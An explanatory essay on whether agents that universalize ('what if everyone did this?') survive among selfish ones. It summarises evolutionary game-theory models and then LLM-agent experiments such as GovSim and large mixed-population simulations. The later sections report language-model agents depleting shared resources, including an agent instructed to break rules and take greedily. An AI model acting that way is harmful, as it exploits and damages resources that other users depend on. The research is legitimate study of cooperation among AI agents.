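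Suppose that in the two-player dilemma σ stays the same whatever the shares of the two types, people cannot see each other's types, and universalizers always cooperate. A universalizer meets a selfish optimizer with probability (1 − σ)ν, so she averages 1 − 2(1 − σ)ν. A selfish optimizer meets a universalizer with probability (1 − σ)(1 − ν), so he averages 2(1 − σ)(1 − ν). The first average exceeds the second by 2σ − 1, so universalizers earn more than selfish optimizers exactly when σ is above ½, whatever the share of selfish people. If σ is 0.6 and a quarter of the population is selfish, universalizers average 0.8 and selfish optimizers average 0.6.

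Homo moralis, who gives universalization a weight of κ and her own payoff the rest, cooperates in this dilemma when κ is above ½. The match between the two thresholds is an instance of Alger and Weibull's main theorem. They let people have any goal that varies continuously with the players' actions, and they keep goals private. They prove that homo moralis is evolutionarily stable when κ equals σ, and that any type whose behaviour differs from hers once it is established is unstable. (With more than two players, a single κ is enough only if the types of a newcomer's companions are independent of one another.)

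A homo moralis with this weight is stable because it already does what would give a rare newcomer the highest payoff. In the ten-person public good with a σ of ¼, the stable type contributes 1 + 9/4, or 3.25, and each person's payoff is 27.2. A rare selfish newcomer contributes 1, and each of the nine others shares her type with probability ¼, so her average payoff is 24.7. A rare newcomer who universalizes fully contributes 10 and averages only 4.4.

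The theorem implies that some other type can displace a full universalizer if she behaves differently from a homo moralis whose κ equals σ. On the four-user commons and in the flood-wall game, she always does unless σ is 1. The theorem also implies that selfishness is stable only if σ is 0. Random matching with hidden types therefore favours selfish behaviour, as in Curry and Roemer's model, while even slight assortativity favours some restraint. On the four-user commons, a σ of 0.1 leads to earnings of 18.5 each, compared with 16 for selfish users.

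The outcome can also depend on the population's history. If a cooperator loses 4 instead of 1 when she meets a defector, cooperating is stable when σ is above ½ and defecting is stable when σ is below ⅘, so both are stable between those values. With a σ of 0.6, cooperators earn more than defectors only if fewer than a sixth of the population defects. A homo moralis with a κ of 0.6 could settle into either cooperating or defecting.

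### Neighbours who know each other's types

Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, examine where assortativity comes from. In their model, the population lives in groups of two. Some of the young stay in their home group and others migrate, so two neighbours may descend from the same ancestor. The probability that they do is their *relatedness*, r. In one version of the model, r is about 0.67 if immigrants fill a fifth of the vacated places, and 0.25 if they fill three fifths.

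When neighbours cannot see each other's types, Alger and Lehmann find that κ tends to evolve towards r, which agrees with the earlier theorem. But this κ applies to the number of surviving descendants, which payoffs do not always predict well. A neighbour who does well has more children, who compete with yours for the same places. Payoffs are a better guide when relatives interact within families instead of competing with their neighbours for space.

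Making types visible changes the result in a way that Curry and Roemer's model would not suggest. Suppose each person can see the weight κ that her neighbour gives to universalization, but has to use the same κ with everybody herself. Selection then favours κ = (r + ρ)/(1 + rρ), where the *response coefficient* ρ (rho) measures how much the neighbour's action changes when hers does. In the flood-wall game ρ is 0, because nobody's contribution depends on what the others give, so selection still favours κ = r. On a commons ρ is negative, because a neighbour takes more when she takes less.

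For example, suppose two siblings (relatedness ½) are the only users of the resource from the four-user commons. If their types are hidden, κ is 0.5 and each earns 49. If their types are visible, the formula gives a κ of 0.2 and each earns 46.9. Two selfish users would each earn 44.4, and two full universalizers would each earn 50. Visibility lowers earnings here because a brother who knows his sister tends to hold back will take more.

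People do better if they can also use a different κ with each type. Alger and Lehmann show that no newcomer can then invade a population whose members universalize fully with their own type and, with any other type, use the κ that would evolve among unrelated people, which is 0 on the commons. These people behave much like Curry and Roemer's universalizers do when types are visible. Knowing a partner's type therefore protects a universalizer only if she acts on it. Alger and Lehmann showed that this pattern would survive once established, but could not show that gradual evolution would lead a population to it.

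### Choosing partners

People can also leave a partner who exploits them. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) study stable pairings, in which no two people would both strictly prefer to leave their partners for each other. Which types pair up then depends on people's preferences, so assortativity is a result of the model instead of an assumption.

This does not help the simplest universalizer. Her utility is what she would get if her partner did the same as her, so in the two-player dilemma it is 1 whoever she is with, and she has no reason to leave a defector. If a quarter of the population is selfish, a matching that gives every selfish optimizer a universalizing partner is stable. The selfish optimizers then earn 2 each, and the universalizers earn a third on average.

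A partial universalizer does better. With a κ of 0.6, she still cooperates with everyone, but her utility is 0.2 with a defector and 1 with a cooperator. Any two such people who are paired with defectors would leave them and pair up with each other. If everyone can see everyone's type, universalizers end up together and earn 1 each, while the selfish are left with one another and earn 0. A full universalizer is easier to exploit here because she doesn't care whom she is paired with.

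Wang and Wu look for types that do at least as well as any rival in every stable arrangement, whatever the rival's share of the population. They do not study universalizers. Purely selfish people can fail this test because they get stuck in inefficient outcomes. People who care only about the pair's total payoff can fail it too, because they accept lopsided splits. Two other types pass in every symmetric two-player game. One puts an efficient outcome for the pair first and its own payoff second. The other, which Wang and Wu call *parochial*, values only partnerships with its own type and maximizes the total payoff within them.

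Both of these types can agree to take different roles and toss a coin to decide who does what. This gives them an advantage over universalizers in games like Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's, where two players do best by choosing differently.

When types are hidden, people in the model see only public labels, such as a badge or a reputation, and know how common each type is among those who carry a given label. The type that puts efficiency first can now fall behind, because she may stay in a bad partnership when the person offering a better one could be an impostor. The parochial type still passes. She places no value on a partnership with anyone but her own kind, so if she is in one, leaving it for an impostor cannot make her worse off by her own standard.

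Wang and Wu show that when some people are parochial, everyone in a stable arrangement has a partner with the same label, and pairs play efficiently under any label that parochial people may carry. Parochial people therefore earn at least as much on average as any rival type. But Wang and Wu explain only informally how people would reach such an arrangement, by watching who deserts whom and learning from it. They also assume that people lose nothing by leaving a partner.

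The table compares the arrangements for the two-player dilemma when a quarter of the population is selfish and the rest universalize.

| How people meet | Each universalizer averages | Each selfish optimizer averages |
|---|---|---|
| At random, types hidden | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| At random, types visible, universalizers defect on the selfish | 0.75 | 0 |
| Own type more often (σ = 0.6), types hidden | 0.8 | 0.6 |
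| Partners chosen, types visible, κ = 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

### The cost of being discerning

Recognizing types and adjusting to them takes more time and attention than always doing the same thing. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton ask how this extra effort affects which preferences survive. They start from earlier models in which everyone can see how much weight the other player gives to other people's payoffs. In one case of their main example, two unrelated people share the resource that the siblings shared. The stable weight on the other person's payoff is then −⅓, which is spite. A person with a reputation for spite takes a lot, so the other player takes less. When everyone is like this, each takes 7.5 and earns 37.5, less than two selfish users would.

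When DiGiovanni and colleagues add people who commit to one action whatever the other player is like, spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If working out a best reply also takes more effort than following a fixed habit, only people who always take the selfish amount, 6.67, remain stable in a single game. But people play many games, and learning a separate habit for each takes a lot of effort. When the effort per habit is large enough, the simulations lead back to people who maximize one general goal, which includes concern or spite for others.

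Their agents are altruists and spiteful people, not universalizers, so the results carry over only by analogy. A universalizer asks the same question in every game, which should help her when habits reduce payoffs. In a single game, such losses can cancel the advantage she gains when others can see her type.

Suppose that in the two-player dilemma, finding out a partner's type lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 per meeting. When almost everyone cooperates, discerning universalizers earn 0.9 and universalizers who do not check earn 1, so those who do not check spread. Once they make up about half of the population, selfish newcomers can exploit them and spread too. Discerning universalizers cannot easily return after that, because in a selfish population they earn more than 0 only if they make up more than a tenth of it. Of the populations that these three types can form, only the all-selfish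 one is evolutionarily stable.

Even without the cost, the two kinds of universalizer earn the same when no selfish people are around, so the unguarded ones can become more common by chance. This is a weakness because visible-type universalizers are safe against selfish newcomers only while enough of them stay guarded.

### Values that parents pass on

In all these models the type that earns more spreads. In Bezin and Ponthière's model, children instead learn how to decide from their parents and other adults. Universalizing and selfish shepherds share a pasture. Each parent has one child and can put effort into passing on his own way of deciding. If he fails, the child copies a random adult.

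Parents judge a child's choices by their own standard. A universalizing parent asks how well his child would do if everyone acted as the child does, while a selfish parent looks at the child's actual payoff. Each therefore prefers a child like himself, and each tries harder to pass on his type when it is rare, because he cannot rely on other adults to teach it. Let A be how strongly a universalizing parent prefers a universalizing child to a selfish one, and B how strongly a selfish parent prefers the reverse. The share of universalizers, q, stops changing when (1 − q)A = qB, so q settles at A/(A + B).

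Bezin and Ponthière prove that universalizers and selfish shepherds both survive in the long run, whatever the starting mix of the two types. They contrast this with Curry and Roemer's model, where selfish players die out if types are visible. In Bezin and Ponthière's model, no shepherd needs to see anyone's type.

In the two-player dilemma, the same process leaves half of the population universalizing. A universalizing parent values a cooperating child at 1 and a defecting one at 0, so A is 1. A selfish parent sees that defecting earns his child 1 more whoever the child meets, so B is also 1. The universalizers cooperate with everybody and average 0, while the selfish average 1, and this gap persists. If a cooperator loses 4 to a defector instead of 1, about 23% of the population still universalizes, though they now average about −2.8.

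So upbringing can preserve universalizers without making them any better off. This result depends on higher earnings not bringing a type more children or more imitators. If children who do not take after their parents preferred to copy the rich, free-riders would become more common, by an amount that depends on the strength of that preference.

### How rules about the pasture change the shepherds

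Parents respond to circumstances, so a policy that changes how well each type does can also change how many people universalize. Bezin and Ponthière first consider a quota that limits how many sheep each shepherd may keep. The quota is higher than the number universalizers choose for themselves, so it constrains only selfish shepherds.

If nobody's values changed, the quota would reduce the total number of sheep. But it also changes how much effort parents put into teaching their values. A universalizing parent minds having a selfish child less, because the quota stops that child from keeping so many sheep, so he puts less effort into teaching. The quota also leaves more grass for each sheep. This benefits selfish shepherds most because they have more sheep, so selfish parents put in more effort. Bezin and Ponthière prove that when the quota only just binds, the share of universalizers falls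 and the total number of sheep ends up higher than with no quota.

In their numerical example, this happens with any quota that cuts the selfish shepherds' flocks by less than 13%. The increase is under 1% of the total, so the weak quota is more ineffective than harmful. A stricter quota reduces the total, but by less than it would if values stayed fixed. The result also holds if universalizers count only one another as co-movers.

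A tax on each sheep also leaves more grass per sheep, but it costs the selfish more because they own more sheep. In Bezin and Ponthière's simulations the second effect is larger, so the share of universalizers rises with the tax, and the tax does more good in the long run than at first. They did not prove this in general. The simulated effect is strongest where overcrowding is most severe.

They cite some evidence that fits their explanation, though none of it tests it. In an experiment in three Colombian villages, participants decided how much time to spend gathering firewood, which damaged the local water supply. When the experimenters imposed a modest limit, people at first cut their gathering almost to the level best for the group, but over several rounds their choices became more selfish. This happened within one session, so parents could not have caused it. A study of 48 irrigation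 systems in India found that canals were less well maintained where farmers thought a government agency had made the rules, but agencies may have stepped in where cooperation was already weak. By contrast, researchers studying a French scheme that taxed high-emission cars and rewarded buyers of cleaner ones attributed 40% of the fall in new cars' average emissions to a change in what buyers wanted.

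A tax that helps universalizers may not last if shepherds vote on it. Bezin and Ponthière point out that universalizers already keep the right number of sheep, so they would vote for no tax if they considered only their own flocks. Selfish shepherds would vote for a tax to make the others cut back. A selfish majority would therefore adopt a tax that gradually makes selfish shepherds a minority. The universalizers would then repeal the tax, and selfish shepherds would become more common again.

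## What happens when AI agents that universalize meet agents that do not?

A developer can write the question "What if everyone did this?" into an AI agent's instructions. Since 2024 several teams have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play social dilemmas with one another. The studies whose agents come closest to universalizing gave every agent the same instructions or recorded each agent's choices without a live opponent. The studies that mixed selfish agents with others used agents that cooperate for a reason other than universalizing.

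### A lake shared by five language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In one version the resource is a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it never recovers. The group can therefore catch 50 tons every month, or 10 tons each, without shrinking the stock. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, follow the same arithmetic.

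One language model controlled all five agents in each run. Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested destroyed the resource within a month or two. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sustained it for the whole year in 53% of its runs. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are not a guide to what current models can do.

The researchers then added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, the resource lasted four months longer. Efficiency, the group's harvest as a share of the largest possible one, rose by 24 percentage points. The effect varied a lot between models and versions. With the sentence, Meta's Llama 3 70B kept the lake and the river going for twelve months instead of one, but it still ruined the pasture in the first month.

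All five agents received the sentence, so the group was not mixed and no agent was there to exploit the others' restraint. The sentence also stated the largest amount that the group could safely take, so the agents did not have to work it out. Piatti and colleagues think that most models failed because they could not foresee what greedy catches would do to the lake. A selfish agent that cared about the whole year would want the same information, since it can catch 120 tons in twelve careful months but only about 20 if everyone empties the lake at once. The improvement may therefore come from better forecasting rather than from a different way of choosing.

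### One greedy newcomer

In a separate experiment, Piatti and colleagues did mix agents with different instructions. Four GPT-4o agents, told that they cared about their village and its people, managed the fish stock for three months. A fifth then joined, instructed to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish were left in future. None of the five received the universalization sentence.

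The table compares these runs with GPT-4o's ordinary ones, averaged over the lake, the pasture and the river.

| | Ordinary group | Group with a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted the whole year | 53% | 33% |
| Average survival | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Average harvest per agent (at most 120) | 66 | 35 |
| Efficiency | 55% | 31% |

The lake still lasted the whole year in every run, but the pasture always collapsed, on average after 4.4 months, soon after the newcomer arrived. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it. The villagers' instructions also differed from the ordinary group's, so the newcomer's greed may not explain the whole difference.

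The villagers were not universalizers, so the experiment does not show how universalizers would have fared, but the rules of the lake allow a rough calculation. Suppose four universalizers each take a fifth of the month's sustainable catch, and the newcomer tries to take 30 tons every month. In the first month the universalizers take 10 tons each, and the 30 tons left double to 60. In the second month they cut back to 6 tons each, but the newcomer takes 30 again, and the third month starts with only 12 tons. The newcomer takes most of those, and the fish stock collapses.

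Each universalizer has caught 17 tons and the newcomer 68. If all five had grabbed what they could in the first month, each would have caught 20, so the universalizers are worse off in absolute terms. The newcomer has also done worse than a patient selfish agent, which would have caught 120 tons by taking 10 a month. Its greed makes sense here only because its instructions tell it to ignore the future. The four can save the lake by persuading the newcomer to take less, as in the run that went well, or by taking only 5 tons each a month from the start, half of what they would otherwise catch. The lake then survives, but over the year each of them catches 60 tons and the newcomer 360.

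### Hundreds of agents from three makers

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed agents on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Three small, inexpensive models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, each wrote strategies for three games, first in words and then as short computer programs. The researchers asked for a "Collective" strategy half the time, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and a "Selfish" one the other half. The programs then played one another for 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256. After each round, players learned how many others had cooperated, but not who.

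These groups were mixed, but the Collective agents were not universalizers. In one of the games, each player either keeps 1 (defects) or puts it into a pot that is doubled and split equally among all players (cooperates). If all cooperate, each gets 2 per round, and if all defect, each gets 1, so a universalizer always cooperates. Claude's and GPT's Collective programs cooperated in about two thirds of the situations they could face, and Gemini's in 39%. Most of the programs cooperated conditionally. Claude's and GPT's came closest to "cooperate if at least one of the three others did in the previous round", and Gemini's to "cooperate if all three did".

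The share of Collective strategies needed for a good outcome depended on how demanding these conditions were. In the groups that Claude or GPT wrote, total earnings fell sharply when only about 40% of the strategies were Collective. That fits a low threshold for cooperating. A cooperator in this game earns twice the fraction of the group that cooperates, so half the group must cooperate for her to earn 1, which is what she would earn in an all-selfish group. If she keeps cooperating when only a third of the group does, she earns about 0.67.

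Another game gives everyone 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and each player who does not contribute also keeps 1. In a group of 64, 32 universalizers are enough, and they get 2 each while the free-riders get 3. With only 31, the universalizers get nothing. If all 64 universalize and none of them randomizes, they all contribute and get 2 each, although the group would earn more if half of them stopped. The Collective programs also contributed more than was needed, and total earnings were highest when only about half of the group was Collective.

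Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of a user with a higher payoff. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game, with 2,000 generations per run. The third game in the table involves a shared stock that regrows, like the lake in GovSim. Welfare is 0% when the group earns the lowest total possible and 100% when it earns the highest.

| Game | Group size | Users choosing Collective at the end | Welfare |
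|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling pot | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Doubling pot | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Contribution threshold | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared stock | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In large groups the Selfish attitude took over in every game. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. If half of the users are Collective, a Collective user in a group of 4 has a one in eight chance of having only Collective companions, and such a group does very well. A group of 64 is almost never all Collective. Defecting in the doubling pot is also more tempting in a large group, because a player gets back half of her own contribution in a group of 4 but only a thirty-second of it in a group of 64.

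The simulation assumes that users care only about payoffs and switch models freely. The exact shares depend on how strongly users respond to payoff differences, but Willis and colleagues found that the larger groups were at greater risk at every response strength they tried. Agents that always cooperated would presumably have disappeared faster than the Collective ones, because free-riders could have exploited them more.

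### Four copies of the same model

An agent that meets copies of itself comes close to satisfying the assumption that everyone reasons alike. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a shared store of electricity that refilled itself, fastest when half full. They ran this with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3. Each copy had to keep its own electricity supply going, and the copies could not communicate. The researchers told them that heavy use would reduce the store for everybody, but never asked them to cooperate or preserve it.

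The store stayed healthy when the four needed no more than it could replace. When they needed 20% more than its fastest refill rate, all three models overdrew it. Averaged over 24 rounds, the store was 39% to 58% below the level at which it refilled fastest. They could have avoided this by cutting some of their use early.

Selfishness alone does not explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish optimizers would preserve the store if each valued every round 5% less than the one before, because that would leave each of them electricity for later rounds. The models behaved more like optimizers that value each round about 10% less than the one before.

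The groups were not mixed and no agent in them universalized, so the study does not measure how much universalizers lose to free-riders. It does suggest that a universalizer who shares a resource with such agents could lose more than the calculations for the four-user commons imply, since those assume that free-riders take only as much as serves them best. It also shows that being copies did not by itself lead the agents to universalize. Each of the four could have reasoned that the others would probably decide as it did, but the models did not act on this without an instruction to think this way.

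### Training a model to universalize

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o further, instead of only prompting the model, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. One copy learned from 400 worked examples of what a selfish optimizer would do, and another from 400 examples for a homo moralis with a κ of ½, who weighs her actual payoff and her universalized payoff equally.

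The training examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before answering. Each player states a plan for three situations: moving first, answering cooperation and answering defection. This gives a partial universalizer some protection that she lacks when both choose at once. Suppose she plans to cooperate first and to answer cooperation with cooperation. If both players followed this plan, nobody would defect first, so her planned answer to defection doesn't change the universalized payoff. It affects only her actual payoff, so she defects on a defector at any κ below 1.

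She has no such protection when she moves first. With the payoffs of the two-player dilemma, she then cooperates when her κ is above ⅓, even if she is certain the other player will defect. If each player is equally likely to move first, she averages −0.5 against a defector, compared with −1 when both choose at the same time.

Before the extra training, GPT-4o opened with cooperation 97% of the time, answered cooperation with cooperation 98% of the time, and answered defection with cooperation 2% of the time. For human participants in an earlier experiment, the figures were 30%, 31% and 6%. GPT-4o's figures were 98%, 89% and 6% after training on homo moralis, and 100%, 0% and 0% after training on selfishness. The selfish copy had no good reason to open with cooperation, given how it predicted others would answer, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it did so because of the choice of training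 examples.

In one game, the moral copy followed the theory in a way that simple kindness would not explain. Two cooperators got 45 each, while a defector got 90 and the cooperator he exploited got 10. Universalizers who might take either role would rather have the second player answer cooperation with defection, since that gives them an average of 50 instead of 45. The moral copy answered cooperation with cooperation only 32% of the time. However, it also answered defection with cooperation 38% of the time, which the theory does not predict.

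Lu and colleagues estimated κ from players' choices and got 0.05 for the original GPT-4o, 0.10 for people and 0.41 for the moral copy. They also estimated that the moral copy strongly dislikes earning more than the other player. That dislike was not part of the rule its training examples were based on, so its cooperation has more than one source.

The models had no live opponent in these games and never learned whom they were playing, so the games did not test a mixed group. But their stated plans show what would have happened if they had met. The table uses the game in which two cooperators get 65 each, two defectors get 25 each, and a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 90 while the cooperator gets 10. Both trained copies stated the same plan every time in this game. The third type in the table always defects, which is close to how OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini,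 played. Each cell shows the row type's average payoff if each player is equally likely to move first.

| | Against the moral copy | Against the selfish copy | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral copy** | 65 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| **Selfish copy** | 77.5 | 50 | 17.5 |
| **Constant defector** | 57.5 | 57.5 | 25 |

The selfish trained copy earns 12.5 more than the moral one, whatever the mixture. The moral copy still earns more than the 50 everyone gets in an all-selfish population, as long as fewer than about 55% of the agents it meets are selfish. Against a constant defector, it earns less than the 25 that two defectors would get.

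Lu and colleagues also had their models set prices in a market with two sellers. When the instructions stressed competition, the moral copy charged well below the Nash equilibrium price, and the selfish copy charged about that price. A universalizing seller who thought only about the two sellers would charge the monopoly price, because both would earn most if both charged it. Training on a few hundred dilemmas evidently changed the model's behaviour elsewhere, but not in the way the formula implies. The main comparison is of how each model sets prices, and it does not measure what a moral seller loses to a selfish one.

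In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had models face different opponents, including some that always defected and others run by another language model. They scored how morally each model behaved on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied little in a public goods game and more in a prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. The researchers did not instruct any of the models to universalize, and the scores measure conduct rather than losses.

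Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude from earlier public goods experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. This is a weaker claim than saying that models which reason more will free-ride more.

### Learning agents that choose their partners

Other experiments use simpler programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studies nine populations of 16 such agents, each with eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. In every episode, each agent saw what the others had done last, chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma with it. Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 0.

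Only the selfish type learned from these payoffs. Four types had a reward that encouraged some form of good conduct, and four had the opposite reward. A "utilitarian" agent, for example, learned from the sum of both players' payoffs. A "deontological" agent, which Tennant and colleagues connect with Kant, lost 5 whenever it defected on someone who had cooperated last time. Its norm is conditional cooperation, not universalizing. The "kindness" agent received 5 whenever it cooperated, whoever its partner was, so it behaves much like the simplest universalizer.

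In these mixed populations, Tennant and colleagues found that certain moral types could steer selfish agents towards more cooperation. But partner choice may not protect a moral agent, because an agent learns to avoid free-riders only if meeting them lowers its reward. The kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating whether its partner cooperates or defects, so, like a full universalizer, it has no reason to learn to choose cooperators. The deontological agent should, if anything, learn to prefer defectors, because it loses 5 for an accidental defection only if its partner had cooperated.

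*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) describes selfish learners that begin by defecting and gradually learn to choose partners well and cooperate. Cooperation emerged only because some agents learned to copy their partner's last move, which discouraged defection, even though at some stages these agents earned less than those that always cooperated. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) found that when agents could punish defectors but not choose partners, cooperation rose for a time and then free-riding increased.

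In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers using language-model agents with different moral types. The agents hunt, share food, rob one another and have children who inherit their type. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents care about their relatives. Reciprocal agents help those who share their concern for others, and "universal" agents help everyone, including the selfish. Universal agents resemble unconditional cooperators, but they help because they care about others, not because they universalize.

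In 20 runs, the universal and reciprocal types survived most reliably, and the selfish type did badly. Which type did best depended partly on how much effort it took to judge others, and the researchers also varied whether agents could see one another's types. This looks like the reverse of what Willis and colleagues found in large groups, partly because of the set-up. Children in the simulation begin with very little health and usually need food from their parents, and Zhou and colleagues define selfish agents as giving their children nothing. Selfish families would therefore struggle even if nobody refused to cooperate with them. Hunting together also benefits the hunters directly, so their situation is often closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

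None of these experiments puts agents told to universalize in the same group as selfish ones. Piatti and colleagues wrote both the universalization sentence and the greedy newcomer's instructions, but used them in separate experiments. A direct test would give the sentence to some of the five agents and the newcomer's goal to the others, vary how many agents get each, and record how much each type catches.

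### What a developer asks of its models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, mentions universalizing as an aid to ethical judgment. Besides the golden rule and the idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society, it suggests asking what principles a model would want a wider class of agents in its position to follow. It does not specify who belongs to that class. If the class includes everyone who uses a resource, the model is a universalizer of the simplest kind, and if it includes only agents that ask the same question, the model counts its co-movers.

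The constitution has no rule about free-riders, but its advice on working with other AI agents offers some protection. A Claude model should treat other agents in good faith, as it would colleagues, while staying suitably guarded and adjusting to how they behave, which is closer to conditional cooperation. Together, the two passages do not determine how much a model should take from a commons when half of the other users are overdrawing it.

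### Which protections carry over to AI agents?

Most protections for universalizers depend on knowing something about the other player, and knowing which model it runs on is not enough. In the doubling-pot game, Claude's strategies cooperated in 68% of situations when the request was for a Collective strategy and in 8% when it was for a Selfish one. GPT's figures were 67% and 9%. An agent that learned its partner was running on Claude would still not know what the partner's user had asked for, and a user who wanted to exploit others could have their agent claim to be cooperative. Willis and colleagues assume that even users usually cannot see the strategy their own assistant follows.

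Software agents often meet repeatedly, but this helps only if an agent can tell who did what. In the game Willis and colleagues studied, players met for 20 rounds and saw only the number of cooperators, so they could not punish a free-rider without also hurting everyone else. GovSim's agents could talk, and they saw how much each named agent had caught. When Piatti and colleagues stopped them from talking, the agents overused the resource by 22% more.

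Programs such as FairBot can cooperate safely by reading one another's code, which is more realistic for some AI agents than for people. The strategies in the Willis study are short Python programs, and the researchers suggest that developers could inspect them before using them. Agents could in principle show one another such programs too, if each could check that the other was really running the program it showed. A language model that makes each decision afresh has no short program to show, and its instructions only partly determine its choice, since different models given the same instructions choose differently.

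An agent that hires another agent or trades with it can choose its partner. Copies of the same model may then meet more often than they would by chance, which would raise assortativity and favour some restraint. But most of the damage in the large groups comes from resources that nobody can be kept from using. Willis and colleagues give the example of an online service that limits how many requests it will answer, shared by assistants that belong to different users and know nothing about one another. An assistant that holds back leaves more capacity for whoever sends the most requests. Willis and colleagues also report that AI companies' programs for collecting training data have already knocked some small code-hosting websites offline by competing to download from them.
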